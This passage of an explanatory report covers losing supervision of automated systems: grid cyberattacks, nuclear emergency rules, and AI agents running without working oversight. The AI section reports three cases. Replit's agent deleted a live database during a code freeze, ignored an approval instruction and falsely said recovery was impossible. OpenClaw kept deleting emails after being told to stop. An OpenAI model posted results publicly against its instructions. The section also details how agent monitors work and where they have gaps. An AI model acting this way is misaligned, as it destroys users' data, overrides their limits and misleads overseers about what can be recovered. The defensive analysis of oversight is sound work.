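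A rough calculation supports CERT Polska's assessment of the frequency. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1,200 megawatts, or 5% of Poland's output. Poland shares one synchronised grid with most of continental Europe, whose operators keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. The reserve supplied increases in proportion to the frequency deviation and is fully used at 0.2 Hz. Losing 1,200 megawatts would lower the frequency by about 0.08 Hz once it settled, to 49.92 Hz. The grid code requires generators to be able to run indefinitely between 49 and 51 Hz.

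This calculation does not rule out overloaded lines near the farms. Marcin Dudek, head of CERT Polska, said an attack on larger facilities could have greatly affected the grid's stability, according to European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks*.

Wind and solar farms that keep running can cause the opposite problem, too much power. Poland's energy minister, Motyka (2025), told parliament that some conventional plants must run whatever the weather, so on windy or sunny days with low demand, Poland can generate more power than customers use and neighbouring countries import. PSE first uses market measures, reduces conventional generation and exports what it can. As a last resort, it orders these farms to generate less. Motyka wrote that without that step, the surplus would disrupt the safe operation of the grid.

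On one such day, 13 July 2024, PSE announced at 11:52 cuts of 600 megawatts from 12:01 and 1,200 megawatts from 13:01, according to its *Komunikat o nierynkowym redysponowaniu jednostek wytwórczych PV i Farm Wiatrowych w KSE* (2024). The larger cut happens to equal the estimated capacity affected by the attack.

If the 30 farms had lost contact on a day like that while running at full capacity, an average of 40 megawatts each, cutting 600 megawatts from them would have meant shutting down 15. Crews could not have reached them in the nine minutes between PSE's announcement and the first cut. PSE could have asked other farms to reduce their output instead, but each farm out of contact would have reduced the total output PSE could cut.

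The automatic response to high frequency would have helped little. By the same rough calculation, a Polish surplus of 1,200 megawatts would raise the frequency across continental Europe to only about 50.08 Hz, well below the threshold. The extra power would flow towards neighbouring countries and might overload lines, while the farms' own measurements would look almost normal.

PSE was less likely to need such cuts on the day of the attack, because cold weather raises demand and solar farms produce little in late December. But the need is growing. *2025_wrapped*, by the Polish energy think tank Forum Energii, reports that 1.4 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity went undelivered in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. WBJ's *Photovoltaics and windmills shutting down as supply exceeds demand* (2026) gives a slightly lower estimate of 1.32 terawatt-hours and reports a 66% year-on-year rise in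 the first two months of 2026.

Operators also need control of power plants when they restart a grid after a blackout. They reconnect generators and customers in small steps to keep supply and demand matched, and a wind or solar farm that reconnected at the wrong moment could upset that balance. The EU code therefore requires most plants to get the grid operator's permission before installing automatic reconnection systems.

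A distribution company that loses contact with a farm has some crude options. It can phone the owner, send someone to the site, or disconnect the whole farm from the other end of the line if it controls a switch there. For larger plants, the EU code explicitly allows staff to adjust output by hand when remote control is out of service. These methods work best when few farms are affected and there is time to spare, so the company needs to know beforehand which farms to visit or disconnect first.

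### The heat plant whose controllers stopped

The smaller heat plant also produces electricity. Steam drives a turbine, and the remaining heat warms homes. Industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run the equipment directly, so they are part of the inner control loop that the attackers had left alone at the wind and solar farms.

At about 7:00 on 29 December, someone attacked the plant's control systems. According to the plant's staff, PLCs had been switched into "stop" mode and locked with passwords that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. The steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. Redundant data links or a better alarm display would not have kept the turbine running, because the equipment that controlled it had stopped.

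Maintenance was under way, and the staff at first thought a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They reset the PLCs to their factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs. CERT Polska credits their quick response with keeping the outage short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

Recovery began at about 7:30, but the attacker remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10 and might have been able to stop the restored controllers again during that time. The attacker had also been exploring the network since 18 December, so a backup made after that date could have contained unwanted changes. Staff who suspected an attack could have disconnected the plant's outside links before reloading anything, then used an older backup.

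The factory reset erased the logs stored on the PLCs, and Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that they were unrecoverable. The attacker had also wrecked another device that might have held evidence. Investigators had to work backwards from the damage, testing one hypothesis after another.

The staff were right to prioritize heating over preserving evidence in freezing weather, but plants can prepare so that staff can do both. A plant can continuously copy its logs to a separate computer that an attacker cannot easily reach. It can also stock spare controllers, so that staff can replace an affected one and keep it for investigators. CERT Polska recommends central logging for the devices that connect such plants to outside networks.

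Logs were also missing at the wind and solar farms. Dragos could not tell whether the attackers had tried to operate equipment there or had only wanted to disable communications, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. Dragos also thought the operation looked rushed. The farms may therefore have kept running because the attackers chose not to stop them or lacked the time, as much as because of strong defences.

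### Ukraine in 2015

Almost exactly ten years earlier, on 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control screens of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Operators at one company watched a cursor move across a screen and open circuit breakers while their own mouse had no effect. The attack cut power to more than 230,000 people, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026).

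The attackers then damaged the RTUs' software so that operators could not close the breakers remotely, and erased computers to slow the recovery, as Zero Day recounts. In both Poland and Ukraine, equipment stayed in its last state when communications failed. The Polish farms therefore stayed connected and kept generating after they lost contact, while in Ukraine the power stayed off because the breakers were already open.

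Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers manually. They restored power within about six hours, long before engineers had repaired the control systems, and the companies kept operating some equipment by hand for months.

Working by hand was effective because a breaker is a mechanical switch, so someone standing beside it can operate it without the damaged computers. It required people who knew the equipment, enough vehicles, and coordination so that nobody energised a line while a colleague was touching it. If a company has not practised this, the only people who know how to do it may have retired, as Bainbridge warned.

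Manual operation would be harder for a fleet of small wind and solar farms because they are so spread out. A control room that normally supervises 30 farms may have only a few technicians to send. At the Polish heat plant, running a steam turbine requires continuous control of several variables at once, so closing a switch would not have been enough. The staff needed working controllers, and reloading them from backups served the same purpose as the Ukrainian crews' manual switching.

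### Triton and the safety controllers

In 2017 attackers used malicious software known as Triton to tamper with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Safety controllers are separate from the controllers that run the process. They detect dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, and shut the equipment down if the ordinary controls fail to keep it within limits.

The plant shut down that August even though its process was not in danger. Each safety controller contained several processors that checked one another's programs. When the attackers' changes caused a mismatch, the controllers went into their fail-safe state, and nobody was hurt.

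The shutdown was expensive but fortunate, because it exposed the tampering. If the changes had gone unnoticed, the attackers might have been able to prevent a shutdown when the plant needed one. Operators would have seen a normal process and what looked like a working safety system.

The Polish protection relays had a similar role, but CERT Polska reports no loss of generation at the two farms where attackers disabled them. Shutting down whenever protection fails would suit a petrochemical plant, where an undetected failure could cause an explosion. The choice is harder for a wind farm. Disconnecting one farm is usually harmless, but if every farm disconnected as soon as its relays failed, attackers could take many farms off the grid at once by disabling their relays.

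Local protection also has to be independent of the systems that attackers are likely to reach. Triton showed that separate safety controllers can still share a network with other equipment, and the Polish attackers reached relays and RTUs in the same substations. A relay that works without the data link is a good defence if the link breaks, but an attacker who can reach the relay may be able to disable it too.

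### Faults that may be attacks

The Saudi plant had also shut down in June, when its safety system tripped. Engineers treated that incident as an equipment fault and restarted the plant, and the attackers still had access when it shut down again in August.

Engineers are right to suspect ordinary faults first, because most stoppages are not attacks. A mistake was even more plausible at the Polish heat plant because contractors were there. But a contractor who accidentally stops a controller does not usually lock it with an unknown password, and the attacker also changed the settings of ten network devices.

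Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 unexplained stoppages during maintenance is an attack and the rest are contractors' mistakes. Suppose also that controllers are locked in half of the attacks but in only 1 in 1,000 of the mistakes. Two million stoppages would then include about 1,000 attacks with locked controllers and about 2,000 mistakes with them. Finding its controllers locked should therefore raise a plant's estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about one in three, which is easily enough to justify disconnecting outside links and calling for help.

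If investigators also know that attackers struck dozens of other energy sites that day, they might start from a chance of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The same clue would then raise the probability to about 98%. The plant's staff could see the locked controllers, but CERT Polska knew about the other attacks.

The two pieces of information were connected only because the plant reported the stoppage, though it did so "for informational purposes" and still blamed the contractor. CERT Polska decided to investigate the stoppage as a possible attack. It now uses the case to argue that companies should report unexplained failures and disruptions as well as confirmed attacks.

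Such reporting will produce many false alarms, and a response team that is told about every blown fuse may miss the report of a real attack. A narrower rule could require immediate reports only of failures that staff cannot explain and that involve locked devices, changed settings or several systems failing together. The team must also respond quickly, because the heat plant's staff had to decide what to do within half an hour. PSE is setting up a dedicated response team for the Polish energy sector, according to netTG.pl's *Polska energetyka wzmacnia ochronę przed cyberzagrożeniami*.

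## AI agents that run without a working overseer

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending email. A person can give it a task and leave it to work for hours. If nobody is watching, or if the safeguard that should catch a bad action has failed, the agent usually keeps working.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide an AI agent system into the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the work. The model proposes an action. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that controls what it can see, which tools it can use and whether a proposed action goes ahead. The environment is whatever the action changes, such as a database or an inbox.

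An instruction to the model is a much weaker safeguard than a restriction in the harness. "Ask before deleting anything" is text that the model takes into account when it chooses its next action. The model may misread the text, give it too little weight or lose it during a long task. A harness that does not permit deletion will block a delete command whatever the model proposes.

### Approval, monitoring and stopping

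People usually oversee agents in three ways. They can require approval, so that the harness holds an action until a person agrees to it. They can use automatic monitoring, in which a separate program, often another language model, reads what the agent is doing and flags or pauses anything suspicious. They can also use a stop command to end a run.

| Safeguard | If it is missing | If it is late | If it is overloaded |
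|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent acts on its own judgement | The agent waits, or acts when the request times out | People approve without reading |
| Monitoring | Nobody learns of a harmful action until its effects appear | The alert comes after the damage | Flags pile up unread |
| Stop command | The user has to find another way to cut the agent off | The agent completes more actions first | A person supervising many agents cannot tell which one to stop |

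Delays in oversight matter more with agents than with human staff because agents work faster. An agent that acts every five seconds will take 24 more actions if a stop command needs two minutes to reach it. If a monitor reviews the agent's work once an hour, the agent can take 720 actions between reviews.

Some of those actions may be irreversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal test in which a model built for long tasks posted its results to a public code repository, although its instructions were to share them only on Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people in the same public contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Only a check before posting could have kept the results private.

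OpenAI pointed out in the same post that approving actions one by one can also fail, because each step of a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result the user would never have agreed to.

### When the approval service is down

Suppose a coding agent must send every command that would change a live system to an approval service, which shows it to an engineer and returns a yes or a no. The service crashes, and the agent then proposes deleting some old files. The harness waits 30 seconds and gets no answer. A fail-open harness runs the command, while a fail-closed one refuses it and the agent has to wait or find other work.

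Programmers can build a fail-open system by accident. If the harness blocks a command only when it receives a "no", it blocks nothing after the approval service crashes. The harness has to require a "yes" before it runs a command. The engineer may not notice the crash, because an approval service that has stopped sending requests looks the same as one that has none to send. A regular test request, which the engineer or an automatic check must reject, would reveal both faults.

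Fail-closed systems tend to fail because people bypass them. If the monitoring service goes down every week and work stops each time, somebody will add a setting to bypass it and may forget to turn that setting off.

### The Replit database

Replit's AI agent builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any changes.

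Lemkin had also instructed the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent later wrote that it had disregarded this instruction, according to SFist (2025). Both the freeze and the approval step existed only as instructions to the agent. Two days later, he concluded that "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in applications like Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He added that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted this.

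Lemkin also complained that Replit did not cleanly separate the development version of an application from the "production" version that customers use. If the agent had held a password only for a test database, the same command would have destroyed only test data, even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

He seems to have discovered the loss only after it happened, so a stop command would not have prevented it. He recovered the data with Replit's rollback function, which returns an application to an earlier saved state. The agent had told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes.

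Lemkin could have lost the data permanently if he had believed what the agent reported about recovery. Zhu and Cai recommend checking an agent's results against evidence from outside the model's own account. The same applies to its reports about recovery and to its much-quoted explanation that it had "panicked". A language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer, which may have little to do with the cause.

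Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. But Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive apologised, and no published account disputes that the agent deleted the database.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on the social network X that she had asked it to go through her email. It was supposed to suggest what to delete or archive and wait for her approval, but it began deleting emails. She told it to stop from her phone, and it kept going. She then ran to the Mac mini it was running on and shut it down there.

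Yue thought the size of her inbox caused the problem. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a task exceeds that limit, the harness may replace the earlier conversation with a summary. She thought the summary had left out the instruction to wait for approval. Her explanation is plausible, though her posts are the main evidence for it. If it is right, the safeguard disappeared mid-task and nothing alerted her.

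As with Replit, the approval rule existed only as text. Yue could have given the agent access to read and label emails but not delete them, and then deleted the labelled ones.

She also had no stop command that bypassed the model. A "stop" typed in the chat is another message the model has to interpret, and the harness may not deliver it until the current step has finished. Ending the program on the Mac mini worked regardless of how the model interpreted her messages. Similarly, the crew of the USS John S. McCain could use the red override button without first diagnosing the problem.

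Yue was close enough to run to the computer. The owner of an agent on a rented server in another country needs a different method, such as withdrawing the agent's access to the email account. This can be better than shutting down the agent, because it also cuts off any programs the agent started that would keep running after it stops. The owner has to know in advance how to withdraw access and be able to do it from a phone.

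Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". A better test is to start a harmless task, press the button and count how many more actions the agent takes.

### Ninety-three approvals in a hundred

Real approval gates solve the problem that Lemkin and Yue had, but they create a lot of work. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one properly, the checking takes six hours and 40 minutes, and few people who bought the agent to save time will spend that long supervising it.

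Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. The company worried about approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they are approving.

The 93% approval rate does not measure how carefully users review requests. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user rejects 70, which gives an approval rate of 93%. A careful user might reject all 10 harmful requests and 60 that were merely unhelpful, while a user who rejected 70 at random would catch fewer than one harmful request on average. To tell these users apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful, for example by planting a few harmful ones and checking whether the user rejects them.

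Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do a job and monitor the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, so the user takes shortcuts. The paper cites work by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The user's own skills also fade from lack of practice, as in Bainbridge's irony.

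Unlike operators in the process plants Bainbridge described, people who oversee AI agents can change the system's later behaviour through their approvals. Developers often train models on human feedback and may count an approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later users even less attentive.

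The short-term part of this argument is well supported. It fits the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which busy people missed most of the failures of a system that was usually reliable. The evidence for lasting decline is thinner. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its evidence on the brain comes from people writing essays with a chatbot rather than supervising agents, and some of its other evidence is developers' own descriptions of their boredom. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential". A direct test would measure how many planted errors the same people catch before and after several months of supervising agents.

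Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the plan unfolds. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it does not show that people cannot learn to do it. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will help, but doubt that any interface can make up for long hours or for a reviewer who does not understand the work.

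Some of their remedies would reduce the number of decisions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the user sees how they fit. Automatic checks could handle whatever needs no judgement. Other remedies, such as regular work without AI, would keep people in practice, much as Bainbridge advised for plant operators. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each request while approving as many as before. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may adjust to whatever the employer measures, for example by leaving a window open to inflate their reading time.

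Batch review works well when the agent makes changes in a separate copy, where the user can discard them. It would not have saved Yue's emails if the agent had deleted them before presenting the batch.

### What OpenAI monitors

Developers increasingly use other AI models to monitor agents, because people cannot read everything the agents produce. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it does this when its staff use agents and during training.

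OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small detectors that check the model's internal activity for warning signs at every token (the word or word fragment a model produces at each step). If a probe finds something, the other layers, which are more powerful and expensive, take over: a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and then a further automated investigation follows. These later layers can examine the monitored agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

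This arrangement saves computing power because the layers that use the most of it examine only a small part of the traffic. However, anything the probes miss never reaches those layers. If the probes caught 90% of harmful runs and the later layers confirmed 90% of those, the whole system would catch 81%. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. The audits are especially important because the recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed.

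OpenAI's monitors do not always stop a suspicious run immediately. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A run could therefore continue for about an hour if both steps took their full time. This rule covers alarms that staff cannot resolve, but OpenAI does not explain in the post what happens to a run if the monitor itself crashes.

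OpenAI's monitoring coverage has grown quickly. Until the summer of 2026, the company concentrated on monitoring staff use of its most advanced models and its largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. By August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and of all tool use by the more powerful Astra. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) had found gaps in the system's coverage as of 21 July.

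OpenAI also monitors all tool use by outside customers of GPT-6 Astra. It reported that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the monitors may not catch a larger share of problems despite the wider coverage.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing cost of running it, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. A company under pressure to cut costs could check only a sample, but it would then have to decide which agents can safely run unmonitored.

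After the incident with the public repository, and others like it, OpenAI suspended staff access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session. The monitor can pause the agent and ask the user to check its work, and the user can resume the session if nothing is wrong. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The results are encouraging but limited, because a replayed session does not always go the same way and OpenAI was evaluating its own system. OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less often. This is sensible if fewer false alarms keep users from dismissing every alert, but each adjustment could also let a real problem through.

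### Should agents stop when monitoring does?

The argument for blocking all of an agent's actions while its monitor is down is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible. An agent can do a lot in an hour, and if the monitor kept no record, nobody will know what to look for afterwards. Blocking actions by default, known as failing closed, also removes a reason to break the monitor. If actions go ahead during an outage, anyone who wants the agent to misbehave can benefit from causing one, and an agent that treats the monitor as an obstacle to finishing a task might also have a reason to disable it.

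Stopping AI agents can disrupt work, as OpenAI's experience shows. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. Many tasks were still waiting in August, and OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays". The pause also delayed safety research, although OpenAI gave that work priority. Research can usually wait, but stopping an agent that is defending a hospital's network against an attack could do more harm than letting it run for an hour without a monitor.

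Whether to stop agents when their monitor fails depends heavily on what they can damage, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a company runs 500 agents and its monitor fails for an hour. Stopping them costs $10 each, or $5,000 in total. Suppose also that each agent does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 hours on average, and that the monitor would have prevented 80% of these incidents. The outage then adds 0.004 expected incidents, so stopping the agents is worthwhile if the average incident would cost more than $1.25 million. An average that high is unlikely for agents editing code in an isolated copy, but quite possible for agents with access to customers' data or a bank's payments. These figures apply only if the outage is a coincidence. If an attacker or an agent caused it, the chance of harm during that hour is much higher than usual.

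A more practical objection is that blocking an agent can leave its work half-finished. For example, an agent might move 10,000 customer records to a new database one at a time, deleting each original after copying it. If the harness blocks the agent after 6,000 records, both databases will be missing customers. The agent could instead copy all the records, check them, and only then delete the originals. If it were blocked before the deletion began, the old database would still be intact. Tasks designed this way are also safer if the agent crashes or the power fails, so the extra effort is useful even if the monitor never goes down.

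During an outage, a sensible rule for most agents would let them keep reading and keep working in an isolated copy, with their changes held for review. The harness would block anything that deletes data, spends money, sends a message or changes a live system. For the few tasks that are dangerous to abandon, people would approve a short list of finishing steps beforehand and store it where the agent cannot edit it. When the monitor returns, it should check what the agent did during the outage before the harness lifts the block. Otherwise a backlog of held actions could go through all at once and leave reviewers as overstretched as Waymo's remote staff were in San Francisco.

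## What nuclear, process-plant and AI rules require when supervision is lost

Under guidance that US regulators endorsed in 2013, nuclear plant operators who cannot read certain key instruments for 15 minutes must declare an emergency, even if the reactor is running normally. Refineries and chemical plants follow an international standard, IEC 61511, on when staff may switch off a safety function and what must replace it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee and stop them, but it does not specify what should happen if the overseer is absent or the stop button does not work. Its oversight duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

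### Fifteen minutes without readings

US nuclear plants classify emergencies at four levels. The lowest, an "unusual event", brings the staff to a state of readiness. Above it are an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. Every plant must have a scheme for deciding which level applies, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, publishes a model scheme.

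In NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), an unplanned loss of control-room readings for 15 minutes is an unusual event. For a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the United States, the readings that matter are:

- the reactor's power;
- the level and pressure of the water that cools the core;
- the temperature in the core;
- the water levels in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor makes steam for the turbine;
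- the flow of backup water to the steam generators.

Losing one of these values is enough, but only if operators cannot find it anywhere in the control room. A blank screen does not start the time limit if a dial beside it still shows the value. NEI chose this test because control rooms have many kinds of instrument, and operators could struggle to work out in time what percentage had failed.

The 15-minute limit excludes brief dropouts. The person in charge should declare the emergency promptly once the limit has passed, or sooner if the loss will probably last that long. A plant that loses its core temperature readings at 10:00 should declare an unusual event at about 10:15 and must be able to notify state and local authorities by 10:30. It must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, immediately after that and no later than 11:15.

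The loss becomes an alert if the reactor is also going through a major upset, such as an emergency shutdown, the start of emergency cooling or a rapid power reduction of more than 25%. Operators then have to follow fast-changing conditions without the readings they need.

Losing the alarms does not count as an emergency. NEI reasons that alarms do not supply the values operators use to run the plant, and that staff can compensate by watching the control boards more closely and walking round the plant more often. This reasoning is sound if staff know the alarms have stopped, but FirstEnergy's grid operators in Ohio did not know that theirs had.

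### A narrower trigger since 2024

NEI (2024) deleted the unusual event for lost readings from its model scheme. It kept the alert, but only for a loss that coincides with an emergency shutdown of the reactor or the start of emergency cooling. A plant running steadily at full power can now lose its core temperature readings for an hour without having to declare an emergency.

The argument for the change is that a plant has procedures for failed instruments and can follow them without activating its emergency plan. NEI also found that with some of the upsets on the old list, it was hard to tell when the event had begun. Operators might have had to search computer logs, which could take longer than the time allowed for a declaration.

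In 2012, however, NEI had called the same loss of readings "a precursor to a more significant event". An early declaration alerts managers before the reactor is in trouble, but under the new trigger plants declare only after two things have gone wrong. The change is defensible if plants respond to a failed instrument just as quickly without a declaration. It would be easier to judge if NEI had published how often plants had lost readings and how long staff took to restore them.

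The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) endorsed the revised scheme. NRC guides are not binding, and each plant follows the scheme in its own approved emergency plan, so two plants may treat the same failure differently.

The 2024 revision also added a rule for declaring an emergency when a plant's earthquake monitor has failed. A plant normally declares an unusual event if its seismic instruments measure an earthquake above a set strength. If those instruments are out of service, it now declares one when people in the control room feel a possible earthquake and the person in charge confirms it by other means.

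### Reporting a loss and leaving the control room

A plant may have to report lost instruments even if it declares no emergency. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a federal rule published online in the eCFR, gives a plant eight hours to report a "major loss of emergency assessment capability", such as losing a significant portion of its control-room readings. Dropping the unusual event declaration therefore extends the deadline for telling the NRC from about one hour to eight.

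After the first report, the plant must immediately report any further deterioration and any plant behaviour that staff do not understand. The duty to report unexplained behaviour resembles what CERT Polska now asks of Polish energy companies. If the dedicated emergency line to the NRC is down, staff must use an ordinary telephone or whatever else works.

These duties may change. In June 2024, NRC staff proposed eliminating some of the reports that plants make about events below the emergency levels. Power Magazine reported that the NRC issued a wider proposal in July 2026 that also covers emergency preparedness. The eight-hour rule for lost readings was still in the federal regulations on 9 July 2026.

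Fire or smoke could also force operators out of the control room. Federal design criteria require equipment elsewhere in the plant, including instruments and controls, that can promptly shut the reactor down and keep it safe. Staff need those instruments because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops and must still be cooled.

Moving control to these panels is an alert in both versions of NEI's scheme. In the 2012 version, it became a site area emergency, the next level up, if operators had not regained control of a key safety function within the number of minutes each plant had set. The 2024 version replaced that time limit with physical signs of trouble. If the reactor was running, the higher level applies when staff cannot confirm a safe shutdown, or when the fuel's metal casing or the cooling system has failed or may fail. Operators already watch for these signs,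 so they should be able to decide faster.

### The worm at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A FirstEnergy company ran the plant, and the blackout that began in FirstEnergy's territory came less than seven months later. The worm spread by sending copies of itself to random addresses, and the traffic overloaded the plant's network until its computers could no longer communicate.

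| System | Lost by | Unavailable for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety parameter display, a summary of the plant's most important readings | 16:50 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Plant process computer | 17:13 | 6 hours 9 minutes |

These times come from the NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), which concluded that the losses burdened the operators but were not significant, because the plant's control and protection functions still worked. The reactor had also been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel.

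The display was out for more than 19 times NEI's limit. The outage would still not have been an unusual event if the 2012 scheme had existed then, because the trigger applies only while a reactor is running, starting up or still hot after a shutdown. NEI left out colder conditions because the plant's safety systems and instruments are set up differently then. A prolonged loss of the water-level reading can still count as an alert in those conditions.

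The result under the scheme would probably have been the same at full power. An analogue backup to the safety display kept working, according to a report reposted by Information Security News, so operators could presumably still have read the listed values. The requirement to report within eight hours would have depended on whether the outage seriously hampered their ability to assess an emergency.

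In a press release, the NRC (2003) said that neither system affects safe operation. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators regularly use both systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither is formally safety equipment. Both statements can be true, because a plant can run safely without a summary screen even though its operators would miss the screen most in an accident.

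Davis-Besse was a mild test because nothing else went wrong while the systems were down. It still supports NEI's decision to ask whether operators can get a reading rather than whether a particular screen has failed. It also supports having a backup that works differently, because a second digital display on the same network would probably have failed too.

The worm got in through a consultant's data line that bypassed the company's firewall. The NRC had warned plants about such connections in February 2002. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the warning but did not tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers also did not know that Microsoft had released a fix for the software six months earlier. Afterwards the plant put a firewall between its own network and the company's, and began keeping a record of every outside connection.

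### Switching off a safety function

Operators at Davis-Besse lost their display by accident, but staff at process plants often disable protection on purpose, to remove a sensor for repair or to run a test that would otherwise shut the plant down. This is called a bypass. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511 covers the automatic safety systems of refineries, chemical works and similar plants, including controllers of the kind that attackers tampered with in Saudi Arabia in 2017.

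The standard accepts that a plant may keep running during a bypass, but only under conditions:

- Authorisation: written procedures control who may use a bypass, and a key or password protects the switch. Operators must know that it is in place.
- Time limit: the company decides in advance how long the bypass may last while the process is running.
- Substitute protection: other measures must keep the process safe in the meantime, and a hazard analysis must have shown that they are good enough.
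- Restoration: the procedures must also cover how staff remove the bypass.

IEC 61511 does not set a maximum number of hours. A single limit would be too strict for a level switch on a water tank or too lax for a pressure sensor on a reactor vessel, because the risks are so different. But a company can then give itself a generous limit, so an inspector has to check the reasoning behind the limit as well as whether staff kept to it.

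In an invented example, a fuel tank overflows if the level reaches 10 metres. An ordinary gauge stops the pumps at 8 metres. If the gauge fails, a separate high-level switch at 9 metres sounds an alarm and closes the inlet valve. The level rises one metre an hour during filling. The switch needs replacing, which will take about four hours.

The safest choice is to postpone filling until the new switch is working. If the site cannot wait, the supervisor first checks that the tank's other protections are all in service, then authorises a bypass from 10:00 to 14:00 and tells the control room. A worker at the tank measures the level by hand every 15 minutes and must close the inlet valve once it reaches 8.5 metres. The level can rise only 25 centimetres between measurements, so the worker should find it no higher than about 8.75 metres, with more than an hour left before an overflow.

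The worker must not rely on the control-room gauge. The switch is there to catch a failure of that gauge, and a substitute that relied on the same gauge would miss the failure.

At 14:00 the bypass expires. If the new switch is not ready, filling stops unless the supervisor authorises an extension and gives reasons. If the switch is ready, the technician triggers it and checks that the alarm sounds and the valve closes. A second person confirms that the bypass is off, and the supervisor records the time.

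A rough calculation shows why the time limit matters. Suppose the gauge fails to stop the pumps once in 20 years, and the high-level switch fails to respond once in 100 times. With the switch in service, the chance of an overflow is 1 in 2,000 a year. A four-hour bypass with no substitute adds only about 1 in 44,000. If everyone forgets the bypass and it stays on for six months, the chance of an overflow in that time is 1 in 40.

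The MISO analyst forgot about the grid model's automatic runs, and the Royal Majesty's crew forgot about the depth alarm. IEC 61511 covered neither system, but a written expiry time would have helped in both cases.

A similar lapse contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, which injured more than 40 people. A tank's gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in. The official investigation found that the independent high-level switch could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position. Staff who did not know the switch was disabled could not have arranged a substitute. Bypass rules cover protection that people know is missing. To find unknown faults, IEC 61511 relies on regular tests of the whole chain from sensor to valve.

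### What the EU AI Act asks for

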